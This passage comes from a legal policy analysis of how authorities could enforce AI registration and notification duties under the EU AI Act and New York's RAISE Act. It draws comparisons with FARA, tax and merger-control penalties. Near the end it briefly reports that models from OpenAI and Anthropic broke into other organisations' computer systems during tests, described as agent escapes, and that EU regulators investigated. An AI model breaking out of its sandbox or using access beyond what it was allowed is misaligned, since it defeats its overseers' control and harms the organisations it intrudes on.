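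A company that uses one lawyer's opinion as a defence generally has to disclose its other legal advice on the same subject, which it could normally keep confidential. If a second lawyer had written a memo telling it to register, prosecutors would see it. They could also question the lawyers under oath, and shareholders or the Attorney General might obtain the documents for their own suits. In *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York held that a defendant could lose the confidentiality of his communications with lawyers merely by testifying that he thought his conduct was legal.

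Confidentiality also ends if the client uses the lawyer to commit a crime. In 2017 a federal judge ordered a lawyer for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, to answer a grand jury's questions about letters she had sent to the FARA Unit for him. The judge found evidence that the letters contained false statements and that Manafort had used her to deliver them.

### The Foreign Agents Registration Act's record

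The Justice Department's Inspector General counted only seven criminal FARA cases between 1966 and 2015. One ended in a conviction at trial, two in guilty pleas to FARA charges and two in guilty pleas to other charges. The other two were dismissed, one because the time limit for bringing charges had passed and the other because the main prosecutor had resigned.

The department brought many more cases after the audit. The law firm King & Spalding's survey, *Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2023), lists 19 since 2000, 14 of them from 2017 or later. That is about two a year, compared with one every seven years before. Fox News' *Trump flips script on left, maneuvers to use foreign influence law* reports that more than 20 people and organisations were charged in 2018 alone, but most of them were probably the 13 Russians and three companies in a single indictment that February.

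Several prominent cases failed. In 2019 prosecutors charged Gregory Craig, President Obama's former White House counsel, with misleading the FARA Unit about his work for Ukraine, rather than with failing to register. A jury acquitted him that September. His law firm had already settled with the Justice Department, paying $4.6 million and registering late.

Prosecutors charged Thomas Barrack, an investor who advised Trump's 2016 campaign, with acting for the United Arab Emirates. They used section 951 of the federal criminal code rather than FARA. Section 951 punishes people who act for a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General, and it does not contain the word "wilfully". A jury acquitted Barrack in November 2022.

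A jury convicted Bijan Rafiekian in July 2019 of acting as an unregistered agent of Turkey under section 951 and of conspiracies that included making false statements in a FARA filing. The trial judge set the verdict aside for lack of evidence. An appeals court reinstated it in 2021, the trial judge ordered a new trial, and the appeals court upheld that order in 2023. The Justice Department then asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently.

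The policy changed again in February 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors in a memo to limit criminal charges under FARA and section 951 to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors" (quoted by FARA.us). She also told the FARA Unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and guidance. Prosecutors cited the memo when they dropped FARA-related charges against Congressman Henry Cuellar, whom they had accused of taking bribes from Azerbaijan's state oil company and a Mexican bank (Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement Update* (2025)). But they continued the case against Rivera, whose lobbying was not traditional espionage either. Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement In 2025* (2026) suggests that the deciding factor is whether the person worked secretly for a foreign government, especially a hostile one.

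In September 2026 the department issued a public reminder of the penalties for failing to register, which Mondaq's *FARA's Future* describes as a possible sign of more enforcement. In late November, Bowman and Ginsburg (2026) wrote in *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime* that companies were still wondering whether the decade of heightened criminal enforcement was over.

### Did the wilfulness requirement make prosecution rare?

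Officials in the Justice Department's National Security Division, which must approve FARA charges, told the department's Office of the Inspector General that they had turned down a few proposed cases because the evidence of wilful conduct was too weak. They added that it was hard to prove that a foreign government or other client had directed the suspect's work. Nobody can check how often each problem arose, because the division did not record how many cases it declined or why.

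The wilfulness requirement does not explain well why prosecutions under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) rose and fell when they did. FARA has punished only wilful failures since 1938, but prosecutions fell after 1966, when Congress made the government prove foreign direction. The FARA Unit's staff linked the fall to that change. Prosecutions then rose after 2016, although the wilfulness requirement had not changed.

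Civil enforcement is a better test of whether wilfulness was the main obstacle, because the government can ask a court to stop an unregistered agent from working without proving wilfulness. If wilfulness had been the main obstacle, we would expect officials to have used this power often, but they did not use it at all between 1991 and 2019. Adam Hickey, a senior official in the National Security Division, later acknowledged this gap. Staff told the auditors that they rarely had evidence of foreign direction, and that before suing they would have asked for voluntary registration and waited for an outright refusal, which they seldom got.

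The unit also had little means of finding out more, with about eight staff and no power to demand documents. The department had asked Congress for that power in 1991 and 1999 without success. FARA's exemptions were broad. Officials regarded it mainly as a disclosure law and preferred to persuade people to register, but some FBI agents told the auditors that this approach wasted a useful criminal law.

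In September 2020, the FARA Unit told AJ+, an American affiliate of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days. More than five years later, AJ+ had neither registered nor been sued, according to Mondaq. A lack of warning cannot explain the absence of a suit, because the letter had warned AJ+ and a civil suit would not have required proof of wilfulness anyway. The likelier explanations are doubts about whether the law covered a media company, or diplomatic considerations.

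The wilfulness requirement probably affected which cases prosecutors brought more than how many. Since 2016 they have mostly charged people who hid what they were doing, often adding charges of money laundering or bribery. The department has continued to send letters to ordinary late filers. The low number of prosecutions before 2016 had more to do with the department's preference for voluntary registration, its weak investigative powers and the difficulty of proving foreign direction.

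An AI register would avoid some of these problems because regulators can measure compute and revenue, whereas it is often a matter of judgement whether a think tank follows a foreign government's wishes. If non-filing were a crime, wilfulness might therefore become the hardest element to prove. But a small office with little power to investigate has enforced FARA, and DIGIT is also small and will have trouble proving even a civil case against a company whose records it cannot see.

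### Four developers

Suppose four developers each trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, worked in New York, belonged to groups with more than $500 million in revenue, and did not register.

- **Miscounted:** it believed it was below the threshold because its monitoring software had a fault that ordinary checks would not have found.
- **Never checked:** nobody added up the compute or asked whether any filing was due.
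- **Badly advised:** it gave a competent lawyer all the facts, and the lawyer wrongly told it that it could wait until training ended.
- **Split the run:** it divided the training between two subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, and a manager wrote that New York would count them together if it found out.

| What the authority must prove | Miscounted | Never checked | Badly advised | Split the run |
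|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about state of mind (strict liability) | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Negligence | Not liable | Liable | Probably not liable in the US; liable in the EU | Liable |
| Recklessness (*Safeco*) | Not liable | Probably liable | Not liable, if the advice was a reasonable reading | Liable |
| Knowledge of the facts | Not liable | Liable only if wilfully blind | Liable | Liable |
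| Knowledge that its conduct was unlawful (*Bryan*) | Not liable | Liable only if wilfully blind | Not liable | Liable |
| Knowledge of the specific duty (*Cheek*) | Not liable | Liable only if wilfully blind | Not liable | Liable |

The developer that never checked whether it had crossed a legal threshold is the hardest to classify. It was spending so much that the risk should have been obvious, and a court could well find it reckless. But to convict it of a crime that requires knowledge, prosecutors would have to show that somebody suspected it had crossed the threshold and avoided confirming it.

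Without the manager's message, the developer that split its run could argue that it believed the split was lawful, and might escape liability under both *Bryan* and *Cheek*. It would still be liable under a strict liability standard, and probably under a negligence standard.

### A civil penalty for most and a criminal one for a few

A legislature can deal with all four by combining a civil penalty that does not require wilfulness with a criminal offence that does. The American tax system works this way. A taxpayer who files late owes an extra 5 per cent of the unpaid tax for each month, up to 25 per cent, unless there was reasonable cause. Wilful failure to file is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

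FARA lacks the lower level because, as King & Spalding point out, it has no civil penalty. The department can do little between sending a letter and prosecuting except sue for a court order. Craig's case suggests what a civil penalty could add. The department failed to convict him, but it had already obtained money and a registration from his firm in a settlement. A company that refused to settle, however, would not have faced a fine.

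The FARA Unit's staff told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that civil fines for late filers who otherwise complied could discourage people from coming forward. The objection has some force for AI developers too, but the "reasonable excuse" rule that Britain applies to late tax returns would address much of it.

Adding criminal penalties could weaken civil enforcement. A company that fears prosecution will route every answer to DIGIT through its lawyers and may say as little as possible. The problem is worse under FARA because, according to King & Spalding, the same group of government lawyers writes the rules, advises people on them and prosecutes violations. New York could limit the problem by leaving prosecutions to a separate office and having DIGIT refer only cases that involve deception.

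Prosecutors may also leave the criminal offence unused, or use it according to the priorities of whoever is in power, as the changes in FARA policy since 2016 show. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires lobbyists to register with Congress, has had both civil and criminal penalties since 2007, but prosecutors did not bring a criminal case under it until 2020, when they charged Jack Abramoff. A regulator should therefore design its civil penalties to work without help from prosecutors.

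Even so, a criminal offence for wilful failure to file would remove a reason for dishonest managers to stay silent. New York already makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information, so a manager who lies on a disclosure statement could face prosecution. But a manager who hides the whole training run and files nothing exposes only the company to a civil penalty.

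The offence could be narrow, covering people who knowingly keep a company off the register after DIGIT has sent it a written notice and given it, say, 30 days to file. Prosecutors could then rely largely on the notice to prove that those people knew about the duty. DIGIT can't send a notice to a company it hasn't found, so the offence should also cover anyone who hides or divides a training run to avoid registering. A developer that honestly disagreed with DIGIT could file under protest and ask a court to decide whether it had to file.

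## How a case runs from the first letter to a decision

A regulator that suspects a company of missing a filing usually writes to it before penalising it. In the EU, the AI Office handles the case from that letter to the fine. It has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, though the Commission itself adopts the formal decisions (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In New York, DIGIT can impose a daily penalty and the Attorney General can sue, so one missing disclosure statement could lead to two cases.

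### Informal contact and the formal request

Suppose an engineer tells the AI Office that a provider is selling a model trained with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP and never gave notice of it. The office can ask the provider about this informally, or invite it to what the AI Act calls a structured dialogue. The provider does not have to answer at this stage.

Article 91 lets the Commission go further and send a request for information. It can demand the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In this case, the AI Office would ask for the provider's compute estimate, the date of that estimate and the training plan.

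Article 91 covers only the provider, so the Commission cannot use it to obtain billing records from the cloud company that rented out the chips. Articles 91 to 93 also do not let officials search a provider's offices, although Mondaq describes powers to inspect premises in cases about some finished AI systems. The Commission would therefore depend heavily on the provider's own answers to prove when the provider knew that its model would pass the threshold.

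### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026, when it sent two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The other, about copyright, went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

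Euractiv counts more than 30 recipients for the copyright set alone. But the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, seems to have meant both sets together when he spoke of more than 30 companies "in two main areas". TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes his statement in Italian. Regnier declined to name the companies.

Accounts also differ on when the Commission sent the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission's statements rule out the later date. Virkkunen told Euractiv on Wednesday 26 August that the requests had gone out that week, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported a spokesman's confirmation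 the same day. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of Saturday 29 August, which may explain Mondaq's error.

The copyright letters are the closest precedent for a case about a missing notice, because they went to companies that had not produced a required document. But missing summaries are easier to find than missing notices. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had listed the missing ones by 7 August simply by looking for published summaries. Providers send their notices privately, through an online system called EU SEND, so outsiders can check only the Commission's list of models. None of these accounts mentions a question about a missing notice under Article 52.

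It is not entirely clear what a company risks by ignoring such a letter. According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for silence alone. Euractiv reports that the Commission can fine the company only if it also ignores a second request. Article 101 supports Mondaq's reading, since it allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91 and doesn't mention a second one. However, Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it must not answer falsely, and only a formal decision obliges it to reply. The Commission would therefore be safer sending a second, expressly binding request before fining a company for silence.

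A company could be fined for ignoring a binding request for information whether or not it had a duty to notify. For example, a model that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold for systemic risk, but its provider could still be fined for not answering a binding request about the model's compute.

### Designating a model that nobody notified

If the provider in the example refuses to answer, the Commission can still act under Article 52, which allows it to designate a model as having systemic risk when it learns of one that nobody has notified it about. It does not have to prove that the provider was negligent.

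The Commission can also designate a model on weaker evidence of compute than it would need for a fine. An annex to the Act lists the criteria for designation, which include the model's parameters, training data, compute, test results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. An outside estimate of between 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP might be too vague to prove when a notice was due, but it could support a designation when combined with strong test results and many business users.

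The effect of designation depends on whether the model already has high-impact capabilities. If it does, the additional safety duties have applied since it acquired them, whether or not the provider gave notice, and designation confirms the model's status and puts it on the public list. If it does not, but the Commission considers its capabilities or impact equivalent, the duties begin with the designation.

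The provider can challenge the designation in court. It can also ask the Commission to reassess the model, but only after six months and only if it has new reasons. Designation does not excuse the missing notice, so the Commission could still fine the provider for failing to notify.

### Evaluations and requested measures

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model if the provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed procedure for these cases.

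The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including everything the provider's own employees can reach. It may also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. Outside experts can do the testing, but the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments.

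Testing a model does not reveal how much compute its training used. Evaluators with access to the weights could count the parameters, but they would still need the provider's records to find the number of training tokens. In a case about a missing notice, an evaluation would therefore help more with designation than with proving how much compute was used.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to fix breaches of Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the authorised representative. It can also ask for safeguards against a serious risk found in an evaluation, and can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. The duty to notify is in Article 52, so it is unclear whether the Commission can use Article 93 to order a provider to submit a notice. The Commission can largely fill that gap by designating the model as posing systemic risk. If a provider offers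 commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

### From opening proceedings to the fine

The Commission can use all these powers before it opens formal proceedings, which may end in a fine. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market before then if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious harm, though a missing notice alone would seldom justify that.

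After opening proceedings, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and may ask for more time before the deadline passes. It can see the Commission's file only after it receives the findings. Its own staff get the documents that the findings cite, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the unredacted file, except for the Commission's internal papers, but must not share it with the provider. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

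The Commission then either fines the provider or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the provider gave it misleading information.

The regulation sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, but it limits how long the Commission can wait before imposing a fine. The limit is five years from the breach, or from the day a continuing breach ends. In the earlier example, the notice for the model was due on 15 March 2027. If the courts treat a missed notice as a single event, the Commission has until March 2032. But each formal step in the case, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. A request in February 2032 would extend the limit to February 2037.

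The provider can challenge a fine before the General Court, part of the Court of Justice of the European Union, within two months and ten days of receiving the decision. It can appeal the General Court's judgment on points of law.

No AI case had reached this stage by early December 2026. The closest cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office sent both companies requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On 6 November it asked them how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned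 of some cases from the press. The companies answered on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, it had announced no proceedings or fines under the rules for general-purpose models.

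These cases could still affect the duty to notify. The AI Act exempts some research, and the incidents happened during internal testing. If the companies successfully argued that the Act does not cover such testing, a developer could similarly claim that it does not have to give notice while still training a model.

### DIGIT's hearing

A New York case starts with the simpler question of whether the developer has a current disclosure statement on file. Suppose a large frontier developer sells access to its model in New York and is missing from the register on 4 January 2027, the first working day of the year. DIGIT writes to the company and gets no answer.

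Under the State Administrative Procedure Act, DIGIT's notice of the penalty hearing must give the time and place, the legal provisions involved and a short statement of what DIGIT alleges. The company may bring a lawyer, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and the strict rules of evidence do not apply. The hearing officer can issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or produce documents. DIGIT must then issue a written decision that gives its reasons.

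If DIGIT decided the case on 30 April and the company had still not filed, the penalty would be $120,000 for 120 days. The company would have four months to ask a court to review the decision. Many cases would probably end sooner, because the Department of Financial Services often settles with the companies it regulates through consent orders, in which the company agrees to pay and correct the problem.

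A developer might object that it has a right to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud through its own judges, because the Seventh Amendment entitled the defendant to a jury. That amendment does not bind the states, so the decision does not prevent DIGIT from holding its hearings. The developer would have to base its claim on New York's constitution.

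### The Attorney General's suit

The Attorney General's AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, announced on 17 November 2026, leads her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) places the unit in the office's Economic Justice Division, where it works with the Bureau of Internet and Technology. The unit's priorities also include privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety, so it may have little time to pursue late filings.

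The act divides the work as follows.

| Duty | DIGIT | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| File and renew the disclosure statement | Daily penalty after a hearing | Can probably sue, if filing the statement counts as "transmitting" it |
| Correct false information in the statement | Daily penalty after a hearing | Can probably sue, on the same condition |
| Pay the assessment | Recovers the unpaid amount | No express role |
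| Report critical safety incidents | Receives the reports | Can sue large frontier developers |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Receives the summaries | Can sue large frontier developers |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No penalty of its own | Can sue large frontier developers |

Both can probably act on a single failure to register, because the penalty in section 1428 is in addition to any others under the article. The constitutional ban on double jeopardy would not prevent this. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the ban applies only to repeated criminal punishment, and both of New York's penalties are civil.

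The result of one case could still affect the other. Under *Ryan v. New York Telephone* (1984), New York's courts can treat an agency's findings as final if they followed a fair hearing. If DIGIT found that a developer's revenue exceeded $500 million, the developer might be unable to contest that finding when the Attorney General sued. If the developer won before DIGIT, the Attorney General might not be bound by the result, because the state's highest court held in *Juan C. v. Cortines* (1997) that one public body does not automatically represent another.

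Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General issue subpoenas before suing and ask a court to stop a business that breaks the law repeatedly. A company that operates unregistered for months arguably breaks the law repeatedly, so she could seek an order barring it from offering its model in New York until it files. Such an order would threaten a large developer far more than a penalty of $1,000 a day. No court has decided whether she can combine this power with the RAISE Act's own penalties.

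It would be sensible for DIGIT to handle ordinary late filers itself and refer companies to the Attorney General if they lie or persistently refuse to comply. The two offices will have to cooperate anyway, because the Attorney General normally represents state agencies in court and would defend DIGIT's penalties.

### How the two systems compare

| | European Commission | DIGIT | Attorney General |
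|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission | The Department of Financial Services | A court |
| Time limits | At least 21 days for the reply; none for the whole case | Hearing within a reasonable time | The court's timetable |
| Evidence | Requests to the provider; access to the model | Subpoenas once a hearing begins | Subpoenas before suing; exchange of documents afterwards |
| Defendant's hearing | In writing | Oral, with cross-examination | Full trial if the facts are in dispute |
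| Review | The court can change the fine | The court checks for substantial evidence | Ordinary appeal |

DIGIT should be the fastest, at least if the company admits that it is a large frontier developer. The best guide to the Commission's speed is its case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission sent its first request in October 2023, opened proceedings that December, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed a €120 million fine in December 2025, almost 26 months after the first request. A case about a missing notice should take less time, because it raises narrower questions than X's conduct did. Designation could come much sooner, because it does not require proceedings for a fine.

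All three authorities have few specialists for this work. DIGIT and the ASSET Unit were still recruiting in late 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Pour Demain and other groups have since urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' compute claims. That capacity would help identify missing notices, since a provider that understates its compute appears to owe none.

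The Commission has the best access to the model, but New York can more easily get other companies' records. It can subpoena a cloud company that has an office in New York, while the Commission's power under Article 91 does not cover cloud companies. New York's advantage is smaller if the records and their owner are in another state, because New York may then need help from that state's courts.

A developer is best protected when the Attorney General sues, because an independent court decides the case from the start. The Commission and DIGIT, by contrast, each investigate a company and then decide whether to penalise it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar arrangement in *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), partly because courts could fully review the fine. The Court of Justice can do the same under the AI Act. New York's courts defer more to DIGIT, so a developer that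 disputes the figures for its compute or revenue should present all its evidence at the hearing.

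## Which sanctions deter, and how large they must be

A penalty deters a company only if it expects to lose more by being caught than it saves by not filing. Gary Becker put this reasoning into economic terms in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a company gains b from a breach, and an authority imposes a penalty F with probability p. The penalty deters the breach if:

p × F > b

The authority must therefore penalise at least a fraction b ÷ F of the companies that commit the breach. The probability of a penalty, p, depends on proving a breach as well as detecting it. If a regulator finds 62 per cent of non-filers, as in the invented example earlier, and penalises four in five of those it finds, p is about 0.5.

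The gain from not filing is what the company saves by not doing so. It excludes earnings from the model, because the company could file and still earn them. An ordinary filing takes little work, so the saving is usually small. It is much larger for a developer that wants to stay unknown to the regulator so it can also ignore its duties to assess risks and report incidents.

### New York's daily penalty

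DIGIT's penalty of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year. That is 0.073 per cent of $500 million, the revenue above which a developer must register. For a group with $20 billion in revenue, it is less than 0.002 per cent.

Registered developers also pay a share of the regulator's costs, about $1.3 million each in the earlier estimate for eight companies. The table shows how likely a penalty must be to deter a company from saving that amount by staying off the register for a year.

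| What the company pays if caught after a year | Total | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Daily penalty only | $365,000 | No probability is high enough |
| Daily penalty and the unpaid assessment | $1.665 million | 78 per cent |
| Both, plus $1 million in a suit by the Attorney General | $2.665 million | 49 per cent |

The first row matters because the law may have a gap. Section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, lets DIGIT recover "an amount equal to the assessments owed". A company that DIGIT had never heard of would not have received an assessment, so it could argue that it owed nothing. DIGIT could close this gap with a regulation that assesses late registrants for the whole period in which they should have been registered.

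Few companies of this size would break the law to save $1.3 million. The daily penalty is more useful for reminding a company that forgot to file than for deterring one that wants to hide.

### Do the larger penalties cover a missing statement?

A developer that fails to register is probably subject to the Attorney General's penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, provided that filing the statement counts as "transmitting" it. No court has ruled on this.

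Lawyers describe the provision differently. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, expressly includes the disclosure statement among the documents whose absence can lead to these penalties. Morrison Foerster mentions failures to publish and report, and describes the daily penalty for a missing statement separately. National Law Review calls the two "distinct enforcement provisions", which does not settle whether both can apply to the same failure. Governor Hochul's December 2025 press release, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, refers to "failure to submit required reporting". That phrase could cover the statement, but the release came out before the final text became law.

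Section 1428 makes the $1,000 daily penalty for not registering additional to any other penalty. Without that provision, a developer could argue that the legislature meant the daily penalty to be the only one, because a specific penalty normally displaces a general one.

Even if the Attorney General wins this point, the penalty may be small. The New York State Senate's text sets $1 million as a maximum and ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes fines as "starting at $1 million". A court would probably award far less against a well-known laboratory that filed a month late. The 2026 amendments also cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations. The maximum for repeat violations is still higher than in California, which caps every penalty at $1 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB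 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026).

The dispute matters less for a developer that hides completely, because it will breach other duties that the larger penalties clearly cover. Suppose a developer publishes no safety framework in 2027 and withholds three quarterly summaries of its risk assessments. If each failure counts as a separate violation, the maximum is:

$1 million + (3 × $3 million) = $10 million

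Adding the penalty for the missing disclosure statement would raise the total to $13 million. By contrast, a laboratory that met every other duty but never registered would face at most $365,000 for the year, or $1.365 million if the larger penalties applied.

### The European maximum and the likely fine

Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for providers with a turnover above €500 million.

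Suppose a provider could save €10 million by not notifying the Commission of a model, perhaps because it would also skip the safety work required for models with systemic risk. The table shows how likely a fine must be to deter the provider, first if the Commission always imposed the maximum and then if it imposed a tenth of that.

| Provider's turnover | Maximum fine | Probability needed at the maximum | Probability needed at a tenth of the maximum |
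|---|---|---|---|
| €500 million or less | €15 million | 67 per cent | No probability is high enough |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 17 per cent | No probability is high enough |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 1.7 per cent | 17 per cent |

Companies should not expect the maximum fine, because the Commission must keep fines proportionate to the breach and take account of commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. A provider that notified two weeks late and answered every question would have good grounds to argue for a small fine.

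Delay also weakens the threat of a fine. The Commission took 26 months in its case against X. If a provider discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year, a €15 million fine imposed after that long is worth about €12.2 million when the provider decides whether to comply. The probability of a fine needed to deter a provider that would save €10 million by not complying then rises from 67 to 82 per cent.

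The Commission may also lack a good way to penalise a provider that still refuses to notify after being fined. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a charge that grows until the company complies, but does not expressly give the Commission power to impose one. The Commission might have to bring a second case to cover the period after the fine.

### What the formula leaves out

Becker's condition assumes that the fine is the company's only loss, which is often wrong. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) that American companies caught misstating their finances lost more than seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. But Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found almost no reputational loss beyond the legal costs in the pollution cases they studied in *The Reputational Penalties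 for Environmental Violations* (2005). The results probably differ because investors and customers avoid a company that has deceived them but care less about harm to other people.

Failing to register looks more like the pollution cases, since it does not directly harm the developer's customers. A bank or a government department might still hesitate to buy from a developer that had broken an AI safety law. The reputational damage would probably be greatest for developers that sell to such customers and smallest for those that use their models only internally.

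Managers may also weigh a breach differently from the company's owners. A manager who gets a bonus for releasing a model in June gains from a delayed notice, while the shareholders pay any fine, perhaps after the manager has left. A compliance officer, by contrast, might worry about losing a job over a $69,000 penalty that would hardly affect the company.

Richard Craswell and John Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) shows that uncertainty about the law can make a penalty deter too much or too little. Some companies take extra precautions, while others take a chance because they might not be liable. A start-up that does not know whether its main investor "controls" it could reasonably do either. A higher penalty would make it more likely to register, but a clear definition of control would do so more efficiently.

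A very large fine may not be credible. The European maximum is never less than €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory owe three-quarters of a year's revenue for one missing notice. The Commission would be unlikely to demand that much, and the start-up knows it. Raising F may therefore lower p, because officials hesitate to use a penalty that looks excessive.

Small fines can also increase the behaviour they penalise. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups at those six centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A developer could treat $1,000 a day as a fee for staying off New York's register. The comparison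 is loose because companies have lawyers and public reputations that parents don't, but it is a reason to follow the daily penalty with a stronger sanction if a company keeps refusing to file.

### Evidence from merger control

Merger control is the best source of evidence on how large companies respond to penalties for failing to file. Like the AI laws, it requires wealthy companies with good lawyers to notify an authority before a deadline.

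In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires the parties to large mergers and share purchases to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually 30 days, before completing the deal. The FTC set the maximum penalty at $53,088 a day in January 2025, or $19.4 million a year. At that rate, the developer that registered 69 days late in the earlier example would owe up to $3.66 million instead of $69,000.

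Penalties are often much lower than the maximum. Ryan Cohen, the chief executive of GameStop, agreed in 2024 to pay $985,320 for buying Wells Fargo shares without notifying the authorities. The breach had lasted almost three years, so the maximum was tens of millions of dollars.

The FTC generally does not seek a penalty for a first failure to file if it was inadvertent and the company files promptly after discovering it and explains how it will avoid another. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment group, benefited from this leniency once and then missed another filing in December 2013, when it converted notes issued by the building-materials company USG into shares. This time it paid $896,000, or 56 days at the then maximum of $16,000 a day. That was about 0.0005 per cent of its annual revenue, so the money alone could hardly have changed its behaviour.

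European fines are larger. US and European authorities both penalized Canon's 2016 purchase of Toshiba's medical business, in which the companies used a temporary owner to get money to Toshiba before the authorities had reviewed the deal. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each in the United States, while the European Commission fined Canon €28 million.

The Commission had fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million the year before over its purchase of PT Portugal, half for failing to notify the deal in time and half for taking control of the business before the Commission approved it. The EU's courts later reduced the notification fine to about €52.9 million, leaving a total of about €115.2 million, partly because Altice had told the Commission about the deal early and on its own initiative. A developer that talks informally to the AI Office before sending a late notice could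 ask for similar credit.

The case of Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, comes closest to Becker's model. Illumina completed its purchase of Grail, a cancer-testing company, in 2021 while the Commission was still reviewing the deal. According to the Commission, Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the fee it would owe if the deal collapsed. In 2023 the Commission fined Illumina €432 million, the maximum of 10 per cent of turnover.

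In September 2024 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had never had power to review Illumina's purchase of Grail, because the member states that referred the deal could not have reviewed it under their own laws. The Commission then withdrew its decisions, including the fine. By then Illumina had already separated from Grail after orders from American and European authorities. A provider fined under the AI Act could also challenge the Commission's jurisdiction, for example by arguing that the Act does not cover a model still in training. For its first large fine, the Commission would do well to choose a clear case, such as a model on sale in the EU.

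The comparison with mergers has two weaknesses. First, most large deals become public, so the authorities usually find out about a missing notice, whereas a training run can stay secret. An AI penalty would therefore have to be larger to deter the same gain. Second, merger notification delays a deal that may be worth billions, while New York's register and the EU's notice impose no waiting period, so most developers have less to gain from not filing than Illumina had.

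### Court orders and bans on operating

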